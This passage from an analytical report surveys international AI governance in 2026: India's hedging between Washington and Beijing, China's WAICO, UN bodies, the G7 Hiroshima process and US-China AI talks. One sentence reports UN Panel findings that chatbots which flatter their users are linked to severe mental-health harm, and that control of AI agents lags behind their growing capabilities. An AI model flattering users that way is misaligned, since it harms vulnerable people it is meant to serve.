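India's absence from WAICO is clearer. India sent officials of joint secretary rank, a senior grade in the civil service, to the Shanghai conference in July but did not sign the founding agreement, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an article in the magazine India's World. The article was prepared with AI assistance, so its account is worth checking against another source. SESEC's full list of the 37 members in August includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa but not India, which makes India the only one of the five early BRICS members to stay out. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which joined BRICS later, are not on the list either.

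India's World attributes the decision to worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. Pakistan's presence among the founders probably also made WAICO less attractive. Pax Silica did not force the decision, since Kazakhstan belongs to both organisations. In August 2025, four months before Pax Silica existed, Indian officials were already saying that they might welcome China's proposal in a joint statement without joining, a response one of them called "calibrated", according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*.

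*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, warns that India risks isolation if it stays out of WAICO while others shape international norms for AI. The warning seems premature, since WAICO had not yet settled its leadership in August. But China wants to expand WAICO's work through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, so India will keep encountering it.

### Chinese models in Indian companies

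Indian companies have been less cautious than their government. Many use Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Industry executives say these models can cut the cost of running an AI product to about a tenth, India's World reports, citing Nikkei Asia. Some start-ups develop a product on a leading American model and then move it to a Chinese one to save money.

Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, worries that any foreign supplier, American or Chinese, could shut off access overnight. A company could keep using an open-weight model it already has, but it could lose access to later versions and gradually fall behind. This could happen with Chinese models, since *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China was considering limits on its models just as Xi was promoting them.

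### Freedom of action or a tilt towards Washington?

On one reading, India got what it wanted from both powers. Both endorsed its declaration, and India made no binding commitment to either. It gained a promise of better access to American chips, its companies kept using Chinese models, and it welcomed Xi seven months after signing with Washington. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. He thinks that if India does shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did when it limited Huawei's role in its telecoms networks.

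The other reading is that India leaned towards Washington because it had little choice. India signed two documents with the United States in February and declined to sign China's in July, so its formal commitments, though loose, favour Washington. India also depends on American technology. The low-cost computing that its government offers developers runs on chips from Nvidia and Google, and India has few alternatives of its own. China is not much of an alternative either, because American export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips, and Bhandari notes that they are busy meeting demand at home instead of selling to markets such as India.

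The figures on hardware support this second reading. Tanner and colleagues report the UN Scientific Panel's finding that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. India and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent or so. During the summit, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged a combined $210 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Jett and Perlo compare this with the more than $630 billion that American technology giants expected to spend in 2026 alone. Even if Reliance and Adani keep their pledges, they will presumably spend much of the money on American chips.

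India's new status gave it little protection from the June cutoff. Anthropic had announced a partnership with the Indian company Infosys and opened an office in Bangalore in the week of the summit, and India was a member of Pax Silica, but it still received no exemption. Indian customers who could fall back on a Chinese or Indian model were better off than those who could not, which is a practical argument for the hedging that Bhandari describes.

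So India has real freedom of action in diplomacy and in its choice of models, but little in chips. The government could do more about chips than it has done, and neither Washington nor Beijing caused it to underspend its AI budget. It set aside 20 billion rupees (a little over $200 million) for AI in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion, according to India's World.

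## Which other forums compete with the summits?

The summit series has no staff and no way to follow up on its promises. Since 2023, governments have set up four other forums that do some of what the summits cannot, or discuss dangers that the New Delhi Declaration left out. Only the one at the UN includes the United States, China and India, and the United States takes part in the UN's AI work under protest.

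| Forum | Members | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Voted against the Panel's members, sent an adviser to the Dialogue | Supports both | Did not vote against the Panel |
| Hiroshima AI Process | The G7 | Member | Outside | Outside the G7, a guest at its 2026 summit |
| WAICO | 37 countries by August 2026 | Outside | Founder and host | Outside |
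| US-China dialogue | Two countries | Member | Member | Outside |

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI every year, and the UN Global Dialogue, a meeting on AI governance open to every member state. Neither can make rules. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. At the same meeting the American delegate called for a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could easily have registered opposition to the AI bodies in the same way, but did not.

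In February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the Panel's 40 experts. It lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to limit itself to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stay out of the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

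Uruguay's delegate replied for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes India. She said that AI could widen access to education and health care if governments governed it properly, and that developing countries must have a fair part in doing so. Spain's delegate said that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, as a "core issue".

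The American objection is more convincing against the Dialogue, where governments discuss rules, than against the Panel, which reviews existing research. It still has some force against the Panel, because a body that establishes the accepted facts can influence later rules. Ukraine's delegate made a more specific complaint, saying that the expert Russia had nominated helped run a leading state-owned bank, which raised doubts about a conflict of interest.

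Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the Panel and presented its first report in July. The experts said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. They found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling these agents lag behind, as Tanner and colleagues report. They also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, mostly voluntary and mostly inside companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

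The two chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. So far, this makes the charge of overreach harder to support.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser. The main written result was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills.

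During the preparations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. So India's choice to build its summit around access, which suited Washington, was also close to what most governments say they want from international work on AI.

A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not authorised any later session, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029.

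### The G7's Hiroshima AI Process

Of these forums, the Hiroshima AI Process comes closest to having a follow-up system. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that lists 11 actions for companies developing advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework that turns these actions into a standard set of questions, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The questions cover, for example, how a company assesses risks, handles incidents and shares information. Companies describe their own practices, so the accuracy of the answers depends on their candour, but the standard questions make it possible to compare companies. There is no equivalent for the companies that made pledges in Seoul and New Delhi.

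The first round produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, a shorter form meant to attract small and medium-sized firms, and companies that use AI systems as well as those that build them. The OECD said that more than 50 companies had pledged to fill it in. If they all do, the number of reports will more than double. The wider participation might also change what the framework is useful for, since the greatest dangers come from a handful of large developers, and reports from another fifty small firms would add little information about those dangers.

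Political support for the Hiroshima process seems weaker than it was. When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, they had lunch with executives from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and adopted nine declarations, but Tanner and colleagues found that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the process. American reluctance may explain this, since the Trump administration had already criticised such codes in its AI Action Plan. Or the leaders may simply have been more interested in protecting children online, which took up much of their work on AI.

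Governments outside the G7 can support the process through a voluntary Friends Group. Neither China nor India helps run it. India attended the Évian summit as one of France's invited partners.

### WAICO

China has responded to clubs of rich countries with a new organisation, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted it later that year at a summit of APEC, a group of economies around the Pacific, after the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres in attendance, and eight more joined soon afterwards.

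Unlike the summit series, WAICO has a founding agreement, a headquarters and a permanent structure. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists promoting "global governance" of AI among WAICO's purposes. The current American administration would probably stay out because of that phrase, even if China were not in charge.

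Most of the planned work is more practical. WAICO is to train people from developing countries, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's efforts. According to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global, Xi used the launch to promise 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries.

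This offer is attractive to a poor country. No rich Western country belongs to WAICO, and its members can ask for what they lack. Cambodia's prime minister called at the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. SESEC lists 13 African countries among WAICO's 37 members, and ten of those 13 were founders, although speakers at a Brookings discussion in July remarked that WAICO had few African participants.

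Critics worry that these countries will end up with Chinese technical standards even if nobody imposes them. If Chinese engineers train a country's officials, Chinese companies supply its systems and the two sides build on Chinese open-weight models, the country's rules and tests will tend to fit those systems, and switching suppliers will become expensive. SESEC compares this with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and points out that most WAICO members have limited technical abilities. It leaves open whether they will gain real influence or just adopt Chinese-led standards.

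Both arguments are about the future, since WAICO is so new. Some of the Brookings speakers thought it was mostly for show. They also observed that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than by diplomacy. If so, Chinese standards may spread through downloads of those models whether or not WAICO becomes influential, including in countries that stayed out, such as India.

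### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss AI's dangers together. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials thought the talks could also help Washington learn about China's progress and weak points. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

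Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue a regular forum and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They published separate accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November", while the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with an exchange "by November". The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants to rename the technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), and kept writing "AI".

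Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly of a serious incident involving their models. But neither government has yet said who will staff the warning channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks these details matter because without them one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary listed neither.

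It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month, and there seems to be no public report of a session. The officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange.

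After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is an American official's account of a conversation, and how much the agreement requires depends on what "involved" means. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "guardrails", but BigGo is a news aggregator and the claim needs a stronger source.

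Trump also told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The administration evidently thinks it can reject global rules and still discuss the same dangers with its main rival. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said new American limits on chip exports were straining relations at the same time.

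Of the four forums, this one competes most directly with the early summits, because it deals with what governments discussed at Bletchley Park. Other countries have no part in it. If an American or Chinese model caused serious damage in India, the two published texts would not require either government to warn New Delhi.

### Do other countries have any leverage?

Anton Leicht argued during the New Delhi summit that advanced AI is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent in China, that other countries have little leverage. If he is right, most governments can talk at the UN and the summits but not decide much there.

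A good deal of evidence supports him, including the UN Scientific Panel's figures on computing power. The 117 countries that outvoted the United States in February could not get it to send a minister to Geneva in July. After the June cutoff, many countries already in Pax Silica still wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in the Brookings discussion.

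The argument is about models and computing power, but other countries control some of what goes into them. The most advanced chips require Dutch machines and are mostly made in Taiwanese factories. The United States brought the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan into Pax Silica because it cannot secure chips and minerals by itself. The EU's leverage is its large market, because companies must follow its rules to sell there, although in 2026 it postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Much of the UN's membership has no minerals, no chip industry and only small markets, and so lacks these kinds of leverage.

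Chatham House makes the best case for universal forums by setting them a more modest goal. It concedes that the UN cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that it can help other countries make their rules compatible. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested reaching a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House says could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk, incident reports in a common format and tests in many languages. A developer in Kenya could then show once that a system is safe, instead of paying for a separate certificate in every market. Groups of countries could also pool their computing power, as the EU plans to do.

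This is useful work, and it needs no leverage over Washington or Beijing. So Leicht's argument holds for decisions about frontier models, such as when to release them and who may use them, but is too pessimistic about the rest of AI governance. However, the two areas overlap. A common format for incident reports is much less useful if the incidents happen inside American and Chinese companies that do not have to report them. The Brookings participants expected little from the UN unless the two powers cooperated on specific problems of this kind.

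### Geneva and Manchester

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the UN Global Dialogue meets in New York. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the Dialogue's first session, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also spoke for some 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that defends human rights online, and said that AI must be firmly based on human rights, a subject missing from the New Delhi text. Switzerland wants the summit to include developing countries and to link standard-setting more closely to science and practical use. Delegates should have the UN Scientific Panel's next report by then, because the Panel is preparing it for the New York meeting.

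The motto of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of social progress and AI's reliable, responsible development, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). This sounds like an attempt to bring back some of the Bletchley agenda without losing the countries that came to New Delhi for access and growth. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge. She ran CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has experience of getting many governments to fund and share a scientific institution. Her budget is small, at nearly six million francs. Switzerland also wants India's help. In October its president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for the summit after talks with Modi, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*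 (2026).

Britain, which started the summit series, will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the group agree on a "Manchester Compact". According to his office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try this, since the United States, China and India are all members and the group is small enough to negotiate in. But it works by consensus, and Trump had spoken in Shenzhen against global AI rules 11 days before Burnham made his proposal.
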